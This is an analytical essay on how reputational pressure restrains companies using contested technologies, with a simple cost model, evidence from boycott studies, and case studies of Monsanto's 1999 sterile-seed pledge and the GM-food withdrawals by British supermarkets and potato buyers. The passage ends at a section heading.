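# Reputation as a restraint on companies with dangerous technologies, from modified crops to AI

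## How a company's reputation can restrain its use of a technology

Companies sometimes limit or give up a lawful and profitable use of a technology because they expect customers, business buyers, staff or investors to punish them for it with lost orders, resignations or a lower share price. This is reputational self-regulation. It belongs to a wider field, conflicts that the parties settle without relying on lawmakers or courts, which Baron (2003) named and described in *Private Politics*.

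Society has long relied on reputation to restrain companies in agricultural biotechnology, chemicals and nuclear power, and more recently in DNA synthesis and artificial intelligence. Many of these technologies are dual-use, meaning they can serve both beneficial and seriously harmful ends. For example, a laboratory can order synthetic DNA to develop a vaccine or to rebuild a virus. Laws tend to arrive years after the products do. Until then, much depends on what companies choose not to do and on their pledges, which are public promises that no law or contract obliges them to keep. This may be tolerable when the worst outcome is a product recall. It is much harder to accept when a technology carries a catastrophic risk, where the harm could be so large that no company could pay for it and society could not simply recover and learn.

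Companies also stop using a technology for reasons that have little to do with reputation, and outsiders often cannot tell which reason applied. A ban leaves a company no choice, and it binds obscure companies as firmly as famous ones. A company may also fear lawsuits, but a plaintiff generally has to show a legal wrong, and the company can often insure against the payout. A company's reputation can suffer, and customers can leave, over something legal that has hurt nobody. Withdrawing a product that nobody wants at its price is ordinary business, even if the company presents the decision as a matter of conscience. The case is harder to classify when a product fails because customers object to the technology behind it. Withdrawing it then counts as reputational self-regulation if the company could otherwise have sold it at a profit.

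The threat of a new law makes these distinctions even less clear. *Self-Regulation in Private and Public Politics* (Baron, 2014) offers a theory of companies that face both activists and possible regulation, which is probably the usual situation. A company that holds back to prevent legislation is responding to legislators rather than customers, but the same newspaper story can alarm both groups.

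### From a known use to a withdrawal

Reputation restrains a company through a series of steps. A use of the technology becomes known, someone objects, and the press reports the objection. If customers or corporate buyers can buy elsewhere, managers come to expect a loss, and the company abandons that use. If one of the early steps doesn't happen, the later ones usually don't follow.

How a company is exposed to reputational damage depends on its place in the market. A supplier, such as a seed producer, develops a technology and sells it to other companies. A deployer, such as a restaurant chain that cooks with a modified crop, uses the technology in its own products or operations. Unlike many suppliers, deployers often own a consumer brand that the public can stop buying.

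A company can face public pressure over a technology it uses but doesn't make, as Coca-Cola did in its dispute with the environmental group Greenpeace. Greenpeace objected to the company's use of HFCs, coolant gases that warm the climate, in its refrigeration. Chemical companies made the gases, but few people consider who made the coolant when they choose a drink. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review (2003), the threat to Coca-Cola was international media attention, not manufacturing costs or anything Pepsi was doing. Coca-Cola announced that it would eliminate the gases from its refrigeration by the 2004 Athens Olympics.

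People can most easily discover that a company uses a technology when it shows up in a shop or on a label, so deployers are again the most exposed. A supplier's buyers know what they are getting even when the public has never heard of the supplier. Some uses stay inside a company or under a confidential contract and never become public. Reputation does not restrain those uses, however dangerous they are, unless the company fears a leak.

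Objectors also need a story that reporters will print. In the 1980s the Earth Island Institute, a conservation group, began a boycott of Heinz's StarKist tuna over the dolphins that died in its fishing gear. *Keeping up Appearances* (McDonnell and King, 2013) recounts that the institute's director did not claim the boycott would reduce Heinz's revenue. The aim was to link the slaughter of dolphins to a company that wanted people to see it as health-conscious and caring. A consumer brand is vulnerable because it has paid for an image that a reporter can contradict, which makes a more interesting story than one about a supplier without a public image.

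Customers must also be able to switch. A motorist who is angry with one oil company can easily fill up across the road, but giving up petrol is much harder. Drivers did avoid BP during the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. A paper from Resources for the Future, an American research institute, found that the boycott grew stronger as the official rate of oil flow and the weekly number of news stories rose. It disappeared quickly once the spill stopped. A company that expects its customers to forget that fast has some reason to wait for a boycott to end.

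A supplier has fewer and more professional customers than a consumer company does, and they can leave only if someone else sells an equivalent. But when one big buyer leaves, the loss is large and immediate. Activists learned to exploit this. *Self‐Regulation and the Market for Activism* describes how they disrupted the supply and distribution chains of companies that were too costly to target directly or that a direct campaign did not much threaten. So a supplier with no consumer brand can still be pressured through the deployers that have one. Pring (2022), in *Who Needs To Be Seen To Be Green?*, uses a similar distinction in a theory of how companies respond to climate change, in which the pressure on a firm's reputation differs according to whether it sells mainly to consumers or to other businesses.

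What happens inside a company is harder to observe. In *From Streets to Suites*, Weber, Rao and Thomas (2009) studied it at six German pharmaceutical companies that faced protests against genetic engineering in the 1980s, using 295 newspaper articles, company documents and 18 interviews. A consumer boycott had little chance of working, because patients got their drugs through doctors and foreign biotechnology drugs were already sold in Germany without attracting much notice. Yet Hoechst had a $37 million plant in Frankfurt standing idle by the early 1990s, and both Hoechst and Bayer moved some production abroad. The protests had weakened the managers who championed biotechnology, divided senior management and made the investment look more uncertain. Activists had concentrated on Hoechst and Bayer, while Boehringer Mannheim and Boehringer Ingelheim, which had also entered the field early,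 succeeded.

The study covers only six companies, and reputation was not the only restraint. The environment ministry of the state of Hesse, under the Green politician Joschka Fischer, blocked Hoechst's permits until a later government restored them. Still, the study is good evidence that companies sometimes retreat even when their customers are not angry. The imported drugs are a case of substitution, in which another company supplies what the restrained company gave up.

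### When refraining pays

The last step of the chain comes down to a comparison. A company refrains when

q × L > G

Here q is the chance that people notice the use and blame the company for it, and L is the profit the company would then lose, so the expected loss is q × L. G is the profit the company makes from the use.

In an invented example, a restaurant chain makes $1 billion a year in profit, and a genetically modified ingredient would save it $5 million a year (G). Its managers think there is a 50% chance (q) of a campaign that would cost 3% of profit, or $30 million (L). The expected loss is 0.5 × $30 million, or $15 million, which exceeds the saving, so the chain drops the ingredient. It would do so at any q above one in six, since $5 million is a sixth of $30 million. The managers therefore do not need to believe the critics, or even think a campaign is likely.

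If the ingredient's supplier has the same total profit and faces the same campaign risk, but earns $200 million of its profit from the ingredient, its expected loss is still $15 million, so it keeps selling. The ingredient saves the deployer a little money but is a large part of the supplier's business. Deployers can stop the supplier by no longer buying the ingredient, because that removes G itself.

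The example compares one year's saving with one year's loss. If the campaign caused a loss only once but the saving recurred every year, the total saving would equal the expected loss after three years and exceed it after four. A chain that plans far ahead and expects its customers to forget might therefore keep the ingredient.

The condition also assumes that a company that refrains will avoid the loss. It may not, because the public tends to judge a whole industry by its worst member, an effect called shared reputation. If a careful company would lose the same customers anyway after a rival's accident, it gains less by holding back, and L should include only the part of the loss that its own restraint would prevent. Researchers who try to measure L after a scandal look for the reputational penalty, which is the value a company loses beyond fines, damages and repair costs.

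The inequality does not measure how much damage the technology could do. Harm to strangers (people who are neither customers, staff nor investors of the company) counts only to the extent that it raises q or L, and L can never exceed what the company is worth. Public anger is also a poor gauge of danger. Graphika's *From Consumers to Culture Wars*, on recent boycott campaigns against American companies, found that the decision to boycott depended more on how people online interpreted and amplified a company's conduct than on the conduct itself. Political and ideological conflict drove most of the campaigns. Graphika sells analysis of online risks, so it has an interest in making them look hard to predict, but the finding fits the chain, in which a dangerous use can have a q close to zero if nobody finds it interesting, while a harmless use can have a high q.

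### What studies of boycotts show

Researchers have measured boycotts more carefully than other forms of this pressure, and Brayden King, a management scholar at Northwestern University, has done much of that work. In *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, King (2008) examined why some boycotted companies give in and others do not. The sample covered large, publicly traded companies whose boycotts were reported in five national American newspapers between 1990 and 2005. According to a summary by Northwestern's Kellogg School, reproduced in NewsOne's *Some Boycotts Are Effective But Not For the Reason You Think*, 53 of the 144 companies (37%) conceded. Companies were more likely to concede when press coverage was heavy or their reputation had already weakened. Earlier falls in sales made no statistically significant difference. Managers seem to have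 worried more about the company's reputation than about its sales.

The 37% figure needs careful interpretation. *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King 2011) puts the figure from past studies at "at least a quarter" of prominent boycotts, and every such estimate leaves out boycotts that no national newspaper mentioned. The grievances also varied. In the 2011 data, religious grievances prompted 23% of boycotts, racial discrimination 13%, environmental concerns 11% and problems with products 9%. Some concessions were small at first. Toyota pulled an advertisement in 2001 after the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson called it racially stereotyped, though it later promised 35% more spending with minority businesses. Withdrawing an advertisement is much easier than abandoning a technology that a company has spent a decade developing, so concession rates of this kind probably overstate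 what pressure can do when G is large.

The 2011 paper also measured how boycotts affected share prices. King studied 133 boycotts, with 177 company targets in the final analysis, and compared each target's share price over two days with the price predicted from the stock's past relation to the market. The average fall was 0.46%, but results varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 3.6 percentage points. The size of the group behind the boycott, street demonstrations and celebrity support had no detectable effect on this first reaction. Companies with more employees lost more, while those ranked high on *Fortune* magazine's list of the most admired companies lost less, and a few of these may have gained.

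Suppose investors value the invented restaurant chain at twenty times its profit, or $20 billion. An average boycott would reduce that value by 0.46%, or $92 million. Valued the same way, the ingredient's permanent saving of $5 million a year is worth $100 million. Even the certainty of an average boycott would therefore not quite justify dropping the ingredient. To drop it, the chain's managers would have to fear a campaign that was much worse than average or that kept going.

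Press coverage matters when a boycott campaign continues. In King's data, each earlier article about a boycott worsened the share-price reaction to a new day of coverage by 0.63 percentage points. One follow-up story did no measurable harm, but a long run of stories did. The most admired companies, whose share prices had held up when the boycott was announced, attracted 4.4 times as much further coverage as companies that were not on the list. In the Kellogg School of Management's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011), King advised such companies to concede early, but the 2008 results suggest that companies with strong reputations tend to hold out. If both findings are right, some of the companies with the most to lose from a long campaign are slow to recognize that risk.

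A company can also respond to a boycott by publicising its good works, rather than conceding or just holding out. In a sample of 221 boycotts, McDonnell and King found that companies did more of this after a boycott began. The increase was larger when the press paid more attention and when the company had a higher reputation. Such publicity dilutes the criticism without answering it. In terms of the condition, the company spends a little to reduce L, keeps G, and goes on using the technology as before.

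Boycotts usually have little effect on sales. In the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research's *Do Boycotts Work?* (2017), King said that shoppers tend to stick to their habits and that the people calling for a boycott are often not customers, as when animal rights activists boycott KFC. King added that companies might do better to wait, because so many boycotts compete for attention. Bud Light, an American beer at the centre of a political quarrel in 2023, was an exception. It lost a quarter of its sales, according to a marketing scholar quoted in Northeastern Global News (2023). Beer drinkers can easily switch to a rival brand on the same shelf at a similar price, but few technologies that companies sell to other companies are so easy to replace.

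### Four questions for each case

Four questions make it possible to compare a potato, a reactor and a language model.

A company's withdrawal proves very little about the power of reputation unless the company gave up something substantial. Kellogg Insight's *How Do Activists Create Change?* (2015) reports that McDonald's began using paper cups in its American stores within two years of a shareholder resolution against foam ones, although the resolution had failed. A company can make that sort of gesture for almost any critic. Giving up a product line or a large contract is better evidence that reputation can restrain a company from doing something it badly wants to do.

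The effect of reputation depends partly on who applies the pressure. Consumers, corporate buyers, staff and investors hold different kinds of power over a company, and some technologies never reach consumers. Where a regulator was also involved, reputation deserves only part of the credit for the company's restraint.

This restraint may not last, because L shrinks when reporters stop covering the issue, and G can grow as the technology improves or competitors profit from it. A company that held back may reverse its decision when L and G change, even if its principles have not, particularly if nobody could enforce its promise.

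When a company withdraws from a market to protect its reputation, it may leave a gap that a rival with less reputation to lose, perhaps because the public has never heard of it, can fill at a profit. The technology is then still used.

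## Sterile seeds and Monsanto's promise of 1999

In October 1999 Monsanto, an American supplier of genetically modified seed, promised not to sell crops that produce sterile seed. Opponents had named the technology "Terminator", after the film. Nobody has ever sold such seed, but this is weaker evidence for reputational self-regulation than it seems, because Monsanto gave up very little and other obstacles probably did more to keep the seed off the market.

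### How sterile seed works

The US Department of Agriculture and Delta and Pine Land, a Mississippi cotton-seed company, jointly patented the technology in 1998. Wright and Clark explain the method in *Terminator Genes*. Scientists add three genes, each from a different organism, to a crop plant. The genes stay inactive at first, so the seed company can breed from the plants and build up its stock. Before selling the seed, the company soaks it in tetracycline, an antibiotic, to activate the genes. The farmer sows the treated seed and harvests a normal crop, but the seed from that crop will not germinate.

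Melvin Oliver, the government biologist who led the work, had two purposes. Sterile plants would not pass engineered genes on to weeds or neighbouring crops, and farmers who could not replant their harvest would have to buy new seed every year. In 1998 the department emphasised the commercial purpose. *What's the controversy over 'terminator' seeds?*, an article on the pro-biotechnology website Genetic Literacy Project, quotes a department spokesman who said the system would make American companies' seed more valuable and open markets in poorer countries.

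More than a billion people in developing countries depend on seed saved from the last harvest, according to Wright and Clark. These farmers could have kept sowing their own seed instead of buying sterile seed, but critics argued that saved seed would become a worse option over time. Pat Mooney, who led the advocacy group RAFI (later renamed ETC Group), expected companies to build sterility into every improved variety, so that farmers would have to pay each year or fall behind with outdated crops. Pollen was another concern, because a plant fertilised by a sterile variety also produces seed that will not grow.

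Defenders of the technology point out that many farmers already buy new seed every year. They grow hybrids, whose offspring usually vary too much to be worth replanting. But a poor farmer can still sow saved hybrid seed after a bad year and get some crop, whereas sterile seed would produce nothing.

### From the patent to the promise

RAFI discovered the patent and began a campaign in which more than 10,000 people from 71 countries wrote letters of protest, according to PANNA, an American group that campaigns against pesticides. Probably few of them had heard of Delta and Pine Land, but in May 1998 Monsanto made a bid for the company, which gave the campaign a much more famous target.

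Shoppers could not boycott sterile seeds because none existed, so the pressure came from governments and researchers. India and Zimbabwe effectively banned the technology, and the world's largest network of agricultural research institutes recommended against using it. In April 1999 Monsanto called for an independent review and promised not to sell sterile seeds until the review was complete.

Gordon Conway, president of the Rockefeller Foundation, then addressed Monsanto's board in Washington. Vidal (1999), in the Guardian, dates the meeting to 14 July, but the Independent printed part of the speech on 1 July, and Monsanto's chief executive, Robert Shapiro, placed the meeting in June. Conway was hard to dismiss as a critic because the foundation had spent more than $100 million on public research into modified crops. The board expected a friendly talk, but he told the directors that the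 company risked angering scientists, politicians and the public. He had told the press beforehand what he would say.

In the extract printed in *Podium*, Conway (1999) asked Monsanto to take eight steps. The first was to support labels on modified food, and the second to disavow sterile seed. Shapiro agreed to the second in October but did not mention labelling, which would have affected crops that Monsanto was already selling.

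Conway was not neutral. Graham (2001), in *Learning from the "Terminator" debacle*, argues that the foundation wanted to protect its own modified rice programme from the controversy. Graham also lists other reasons for Monsanto to retreat, including a damaged image, a falling share price and the risk of deterring foreign companies that might buy it.

Vidal reports that Monsanto's shares had lost 35% of their value in a year while Wall Street as a whole rose 30%, and that Deutsche Bank twice advised investors to sell. Sterile seed alone does not explain that loss. European supermarkets were rejecting modified food in general, and American corn exports to the European Union had reportedly dropped 96% in a year. But Monsanto could remove the grievance over sterile seed without withdrawing any product.

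### What Monsanto gave up

On 4 October, Shapiro (1999) committed Monsanto "not to commercialize sterile seed technologies" in *Open Letter From Monsanto CEO Robert B. Shapiro To Rockefeller Foundation President*. He set no time limit and made no exception for particular crops. Vidal reported that the company would also stop research, but Shapiro had promised only not to commercialize the technologies.

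Shapiro also acknowledged that Monsanto was giving up little. The company did "not yet own any sterile seed technology" and would acquire the Delta and Pine Land version only if the merger went through. That version was at least five years from the market and might never work commercially. Shapiro called the usefulness of sterile seed "speculative". RAFI's *Terminator Terminated?* (1999) disputed the claim about ownership and cited a second Monsanto patent from 1997, but the number it gave belongs to an international patent application, which gives no exclusive rights by itself.

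Monsanto kept another way to make farmers buy new seed each year. It held patents on methods that leave the seed fertile and had studied one that would switch off only the valuable engineered trait, such as insect resistance, so a farmer who replanted the seed would get an ordinary crop. Shapiro said the company was not spending money on these methods, but he did not rule out using them and committed only to waiting for a full public discussion first. The Western Producer reported that the president of Canada's National Farmers Union noticed this and called the promise "welcome news in a very small sort of way".

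A calculation with invented figures gives an idea of what the promise cost Monsanto. Suppose sterile seed had one chance in four of working and would then have earned the company $100 million a year, beginning in the sixth year. At a discount rate of 10%, that income would be worth $1 billion at the end of the fifth year and about $620 million in 1999. A quarter of that is $155 million, or about two months of Monsanto's profit, which by Vidal's figures was $476 million in the first half of 1999. This estimate is generous because it assumes that the income would never end, although patents expire, and because it leaves out the cost of development. *Genetically Modified Crops* (2023), published by Bayer, the German company that later bought Monsanto, puts the cost of bringing a modified seed trait to market at $115 million.

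In the condition from the previous section, G was small and distant, while L included Monsanto's whole business in modified crops. Almost any chance of calming the opposition would have justified the promise. The promise is therefore weak evidence about whether reputation could make a company abandon something valuable.

### The words "in food crops"

Monsanto soon backed out of the merger, but Delta and Pine Land kept working on sterile seeds. "We never stopped," one of its vice presidents told Wright and Clark. In a trial in 2000, Oliver's system kept all of the tobacco seed from germinating, and the company later took over the research to adapt the system to cotton.

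Meanwhile Roger Krueger, a Monsanto employee, attended United Nations meetings on behalf of industry associations and co-wrote a 2003 seed-industry paper that praised the technology's benefits to farmers. Monsanto's 2005 Pledge Report, a public account of its commitments, described the 1999 promise as one not to sell sterile seed "in food crops". Shapiro had not limited the promise to food crops. The new wording left Monsanto room to sell sterile cotton seed, and cotton was the crop in which Delta and Pine Land was trying to make the technology work.

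Campaigners reported the change on 20 February 2006 in ETC Group's *Monsanto May Commercialize Terminator* (2006), and more than 300 organisations declared their support for a worldwide ban. ETC Group (2006) also published the emails that followed. Tony Combes, Monsanto's director of corporate affairs in Britain, first told reporters that nothing had changed. As proof, he quoted Shapiro's statement that Monsanto did "not rule out their future development and use". But Combes was defending a policy on sterile seed with a statement Shapiro had made about the methods that leave seed fertile.

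Lucy Sharratt, who coordinated the Ban Terminator Campaign, asked whether the promise still covered all crops. Combes answered on 24 February that it covered all of Monsanto's agricultural crops. Sharratt pointed out that the company's website still contradicted this and asked which statement was correct. Three days later Diane Herndon, Monsanto's director of public policy, apologised for the confusion. She wrote that Monsanto still stood by its promise on sterile seed, "Period", and that the company would be able to remove the conflicting wording when it redesigned its website.

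Herndon explained that the company had only meant to distinguish sterile seed from methods that switch off a trait. ETC Group did not believe the change was an accident. It said that Krueger had also described the policy as a promise about food crops when speaking to one of its staff in January. Combes, too, had at first defended the wording rather than correcting it. I think the change was probably deliberate, though the emails do not prove it.

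The correction came a week after the campaign spoke up. It was possible because Shapiro's letter was public and short, and because somebody still cared enough six years later to compare the two texts. The timing was also good, because governments were due to discuss sterile seed at a United Nations meeting in March. The campaigners copied Sharratt's first letter to Monsanto's chief executive and to the Rockefeller Foundation, which had received the original promise.

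Outsiders could check Monsanto's words much more easily than its research. Sharratt had also asked whether the company was developing sterility in cotton, grass, trees or flax. Combes had told reporters that any development of the technology "does not involve us", but the campaign could not verify that.

The correction did not last either. An undated Genetic Literacy Project article, which appeared after Monsanto finally bought Delta and Pine Land in 2007, quotes what it calls Monsanto's current pledge, which again includes the words "in food crops", twice. The company added that it had no plans or research that would violate the commitment, but work on sterile cotton would not have violated a commitment about food crops. The exception mattered more than it had in 2005 because Monsanto now owned the cotton company and its share of the patent.

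Bayer bought Monsanto in 2018. In its 2023 report, the company says it relies on patents and similar rights to protect modified seed, but does not intend to enforce them against smallholders who save seed for their own use to escape extreme poverty. This addresses part of what worried Conway, but it does not renew Shapiro's commitment not to sell sterile seed. No contract bound Monsanto to that commitment, so Bayer did not inherit a contractual duty to keep it.

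### Why nobody has sold it

Governments also acted. In 2000 the member countries of the Convention on Biological Diversity, a United Nations treaty, adopted a recommendation on "genetic use restriction technologies", a technical term that covers both sterile seed and trait-switching. They advised governments not to approve field tests until scientific data could justify them, and advised against commercial use until strictly controlled assessments had covered the effects on ecology, farmers' livelihoods, food security and health. The text appears in the convention's *Genetic Use Restriction Technologies (GURTs)*.

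Campaigners now call the recommendation a moratorium, but at the time RAFI (2000) complained that the countries had failed to impose a ban. The recommendation is conditional, and each government decides whether to follow it. The United States is home to the patent's owners and has the largest area of modified crops, but it is not a member of the Convention.

In 2006 the industry tried to loosen the recommendation. A draft for the meeting in Curitiba, Brazil, would have allowed governments to assess the risks of these technologies case by case. Australia, New Zealand and Switzerland supported the draft, as Bridges Trade BioRes (2006) reported. Malaysia, speaking for a large group of developing countries and backed by Argentina and Norway, asked to delete that passage, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 23 March 2006* (2006). The developing countries prevailed,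 and the moratorium stayed in place.

National laws were a stronger restraint than Monsanto's promise. India banned sterile-seed technology, and Brazil prohibited even research on it. By Bayer's figures, those two countries had 37% of the world's area of modified crops in 2022, so their laws closed a large part of the potential market. The laws also applied to every seed company, including those that had made no promise.

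The best evidence on the strength of Monsanto's promise comes from companies it did not bind. RAFI counted at least 31 patents with claims involving seed sterilisation, held by more than a dozen companies and public institutes. Delta and Pine Land had made no pledge, operated in a country outside the Convention and openly wanted to sell the seed. It still had no product when Monsanto bought it, eight years after Shapiro's letter. Monsanto's promise cannot explain the lack of a product, except perhaps indirectly, if the failed merger deprived Delta and Pine Land of money and expertise.

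Technical problems are a better explanation. Delta and Pine Land admitted that cotton was harder to adapt than tobacco, and it was looking for a way to activate the genes without tetracycline. The commercial case was also weak. Many farmers already buy new seed each year because they grow hybrids, and patents let seed companies legally stop others from replanting. The poor farmers whom campaigners most wanted to protect had little to spend. An agricultural economist at Purdue University told Purdue News in 2002 that major seed companies did not see them as attractive customers.

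I therefore rank weak technical and commercial prospects first, national bans second and Monsanto's promise third. The three causes are hard to separate completely, because the campaign helped produce the bans and the promise, and public hostility made any product harder to sell. The promise may have mattered most after 2007, when Monsanto could have pursued the technology itself, but by then the promise included an exception for cotton. The original patents have since expired.

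No rival took Monsanto's place, but this is weak evidence of restraint because nobody had a working product to sell. Companies did keep the option of developing one. AstraZeneca, a British competitor, had promised in June 1999 not to sell sterile seed. Its seed business became part of Syngenta, which by 2001 controlled at least six patents on the technology, according to a RAFI release reproduced in GMWatch's *New terminator patent goes to Syngenta*.

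### A safeguard that companies also gave up

Some scientists think the campaign stopped something useful. A modified crop that cannot reproduce cannot spread its new genes for long, and Oliver continued to defend sterility on those grounds. The president of the Canola Council of Canada told The Western Producer that sterility would also stop a crop from coming up unwanted in the following year's field. Even the countries that adopted the 2000 recommendation asked for studies of whether the technology could limit gene flow.

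Monsanto kept open the option of switching off a trait while leaving the seed fertile. This method would do less for containment, because the engineered gene could still spread, although it would be inactive. Monsanto thus kept a way to protect its income and gave up the method with the stronger claim to be a safeguard.

It is uncertain how good a safeguard sterile seed would have been. The result in tobacco was perfect, but the system depends on activating the genes in every seed a company sells. Any seed the treatment missed would grow into a fertile plant with all its engineered genes. Environmental groups also feared that pollen from the crop would sterilise the seed of wild relatives. Oliver answered that the damage would end after one generation, and the critics replied that farmers would repeat it with every planting.

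Monsanto could have promised to use sterility only for containment. This would have kept the possible benefit, but campaigners would have found the promise much harder to monitor, because the same sterile seed both stops its genes from spreading and forces farmers to buy new seed. The dispute over the words "in food crops" suggests how much freedom even a short exception gives a company.

The case for an exception is strongest for plants that produce medicines, because an escaped gene could put a drug into somebody's food. In 2013 Brazil considered relaxing its prohibition for such plants, and opponents again warned that "suicide seeds" would threaten millions of small farmers, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Terminator seeds will not usher in an agricultural judgment day* (2013).

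## Supermarkets, fast food and the genetically modified potato

Monsanto's promise about sterile seed concerned a product nobody had ever sold, but in the same period food companies in Europe and North America were giving up modified ingredients they already used. These companies were deployers with famous brands and little stake in biotechnology beyond a slightly cheaper or better ingredient. British supermarkets moved first, and North American makers of french fries and potato chips began to follow before the end of 1999.

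### How British supermarkets dropped modified food

Genetically modified food first went on sale in Britain without much trouble. In the late 1990s Sainsbury's and Safeway sold clearly labelled cans of purée made from modified tomatoes, beside the ordinary cans and for about 18% less. By the time the stock ran out, modified food had become so controversial that the chains did not reorder, according to The Conversation's *Whatever happened to bans on GM produce in British supermarkets*.

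Soya caused more anger because shoppers could not avoid it. American exporters shipped modified and ordinary beans mixed together, and manufacturers used them in processed food that was not labelled. The first shipments arrived in late 1996, during the scandal over "mad cow" disease, which had spread through cattle feed containing animal remains. *Making Europe unsafe for agbiotech* (Levidow, 2009) describes how campaigners used that scandal to cast doubt on official assurances about modified food. A spokeswoman for the British Retail Consortium, which represents most of the country's shops, told The Independent that Americans trusted their food regulator, while Britons had become distrustful after several food crises.

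Iceland, a frozen-food chain, was the first to act. In March 1998 it promised that all its own-label food would be free of modified ingredients from May. Farmers Weekly's *Iceland pledge GM-free food* (1998) reported that many in the industry thought such a guarantee impossible, but that Iceland had found suppliers, mainly in the United States, who would keep ordinary soya separate.

Iceland's decision does not quite fit the definition of reputational self-regulation, because Malcolm Walker, who ran the company, acted partly out of conviction. He had received hundreds of letters from customers, but he was also a long-standing member of Greenpeace, and in GMWatch's *GM food was "foisted on consumers with no real understanding"* he recalls the move as "very much my personal decision". The decision still put commercial pressure on his competitors, because Iceland advertised its guarantee in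 national newspapers and told readers that other food companies were treating them as "guinea pigs".

The larger chains held out for about a year. Early in 1999 Safeway still intended to sell modified products that regulators had approved and that benefited consumers. Marks & Spencer then withdrew modified ingredients from all its food, although its spokesman said the company believed "there is a place for genetic modification", according to The Irish Times' *Marks & Spencer says No to GM food*. Sainsbury's made a similar promise within weeks. At the end of April Tesco, the biggest chain, and Unilever, the world's largest food manufacturer, also gave in, hours after a cabinet minister had defended modified food in Parliament, according to Waugh (1999) in *Tesco and Unilever ban GM products banned*.

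Most customers had not asked supermarkets to remove modified products. *Food giants join GM ban* (Farmers Weekly, 1999) reported that one in four people in a Tesco survey wanted them off the shelves. Marks & Spencer told a House of Lords inquiry that its customers had demanded the change, but when questioned, it said the share was rather small. A minority was enough because removing the products would please some customers and annoy almost nobody. Tesco's technical director said customers saw no new benefit in them. Removal was also manageable, since Tesco had found modified soya or maize in a little over 150 of its 20,000 own-label products, less than 1%.

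### Why the shops gave way

In *Fighting "frankenfoods"* (Schurman, 2004), the sociologist Rachel Schurman argues that the movement in Western Europe was so effective primarily because of the structure of the industry it targeted. She uses "structure" to mean the economic, organisational and cultural features of an industry that make its companies easier or harder for a movement to change.

British food retailing was easy to change. A few large chains sold much of the country's food, so campaigners had to persuade only a few boards. The chains also competed through their own brands, which they had built up as a sign of quality. Levidow thinks this made them more sensitive to customers' worries. They could also replace modified soya with ordinary soya without shoppers tasting a difference. Once several chains had switched, the pressure on the rest increased. By April 1999 environmentalists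 were criticising Tesco as the only big chain that had refused to respond.

Schurman and Munro (2009), in *Targeting capital*, extended the argument by comparing Britain with the United States. The British movement effectively closed the market for modified food, while the American one had a negligible impact. Schurman and Munro attributed much of the difference to how supply chains worked in each country and to the culture of the companies in them. A comparison of two countries cannot establish this, because they also differed in other ways, including how far people trusted the food regulator. But it is evidence against the simpler explanation that companies give way wherever activists are determined enough.

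Governments also deserve some of the credit, and in parts of Europe they acted before the shops did. In 1997 several countries, including Austria, banned modified maize that the European Union had approved. When supermarkets in those countries refused modified maize, they were partly following their governments. Britain is better evidence for the power of reputation because its ministers supported modified crops.

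Even in Britain, the law helped by making modified ingredients visible to shoppers, who could not otherwise have known which products to avoid. In 1998 the European Union began to require labels on food with detectable modified content. According to Levidow, retailers removed modified grain from their own brands rather than print the label. The supermarkets' withdrawal also influenced the law. In June 1999, after it had happened, several environment ministers declared that they would oppose any new approvals until the rules were stricter, partly to restore "public and market confidence". New approvals then stopped for several years.

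*Consumer activism, EU institutions and global markets* (2007) treats the outcome as a rare achievement that depended on peculiar circumstances. One was presumably the timing of mad cow disease, which campaigners could not control.

The retailers had also promised not to sell pork or poultry from animals raised on modified feed, but most dropped this commitment after about ten years. Asda dropped it in 2010 and Morrisons in 2012, and by 2013 Waitrose was the only large chain that still kept it. The Conversation found no noticeable reaction from consumers. Marks & Spencer was still keeping modified ingredients out of its own-label food in 2014.

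The feed promise was probably the more expensive one to keep, since animals eat most of the world's soya. It was also easier to abandon quietly, because European law does not require a label on meat from animals that ate modified feed. However, visibility alone does not explain what consumers punish. Modified soya oil stayed on sale throughout, and distributors said that sales did not change when labelling became compulsory in 2004, by which time few shoppers seem to have been checking labels.

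### NewLeaf and the french-fry makers

Schurman and Munro's verdict on the American movement has at least one exception, the potato. The Colorado potato beetle can strip a potato field of its leaves, and by the early 1990s it had become resistant to so many insecticides that some American growers had no effective chemical left. Monsanto gave the potato a bacterial gene for a toxin that repelled the beetle. In 1995 it launched the potato as NewLeaf, its first modified crop.

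Farmers liked the genetically modified potato at first because they could spray much less. Kilman (2000), in *Monsanto's Biotech Spud Is Being Pulled From the Fryer at Fast-Food Chain*, reported that American plantings grew from 10,000 acres in 1996 to about 50,000 in 1999, out of roughly a million acres of potatoes.

Some shoppers liked it too when they had the choice. In 1999 Monsanto sold fresh NewLeaf potatoes in the grocery shops of Prince Edward Island, a Canadian province where farm pesticides had washed into rivers and killed fish. It advertised the potatoes openly as needing less pesticide, and the whole crop sold at a premium price. The market was small and had an unusual local grievance against pesticides, so these sales are weak evidence about shoppers elsewhere. People who bought french fries never got a similar choice, because the fries carried no NewLeaf label and the companies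 that made and sold them decided which potatoes to use.

McCain Foods, a Canadian company and the world's largest producer of french fries, announced at the end of November 1999 that it would stop using modified crops. A spokesperson said the company was responding to consumer demand and had found no problem with the technology, according to Farmers Weekly's *McCain blows cool on GMpotatoes* (1999).

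By the following April, McDonald's was telling its suppliers to stop using NewLeaf, and J.R. Simplot, one of the largest, was telling its farmers not to grow it. Frito-Lay, which makes Lay's and Ruffles potato chips, told its farmers the same thing. Burger King said its suppliers had assured it that its fries contained no modified potatoes. The hamburger chain Hardee's had not asked its suppliers for anything but was considering a change.

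Sometimes a buyer's question was enough to make a grower drop the modified potato. Ronald Offutt, one of the country's largest potato growers, supplied Procter & Gamble with potato flakes for Pringles. About a fifth of his company's potatoes in 1999 were NewLeaf. When Procter & Gamble asked how long he would need to supply only conventional potatoes, he gave up NewLeaf altogether.

As in British retailing, a few large buyers dominated this market. The Western Producer's *Consumers rule* (2001) quoted Mark McCauley, a McCain vice-president, as saying that three customers bought 45% of the french fries sold in the world, and that when they were nervous, "we have to listen". Campaigners therefore only had to worry a few restaurant chains, whose suppliers would respond to their concerns, and did not need to persuade the American public or potato farmers. This may be why a movement with so little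 effect on American agriculture as a whole could close the market for genetically modified potatoes.

Most of these companies made no pledge. McDonald's would not discuss its potato policy with Kilman. An outsider would have found such a policy hard to monitor, but the companies could enforce it themselves because they chose what to buy. PotatoPro's *Idaho growers eye BASF's new GM potato* reported that, more than ten years later, processors were still asking a former NewLeaf grower in Idaho for a certificate that his fields were free of the NewLeaf gene.

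NewLeaf's acreage fell by about half in 2000. In March 2001 Monsanto confirmed that it would stop selling the seed in the United States and Canada after that spring.

### Whether NewLeaf was already failing

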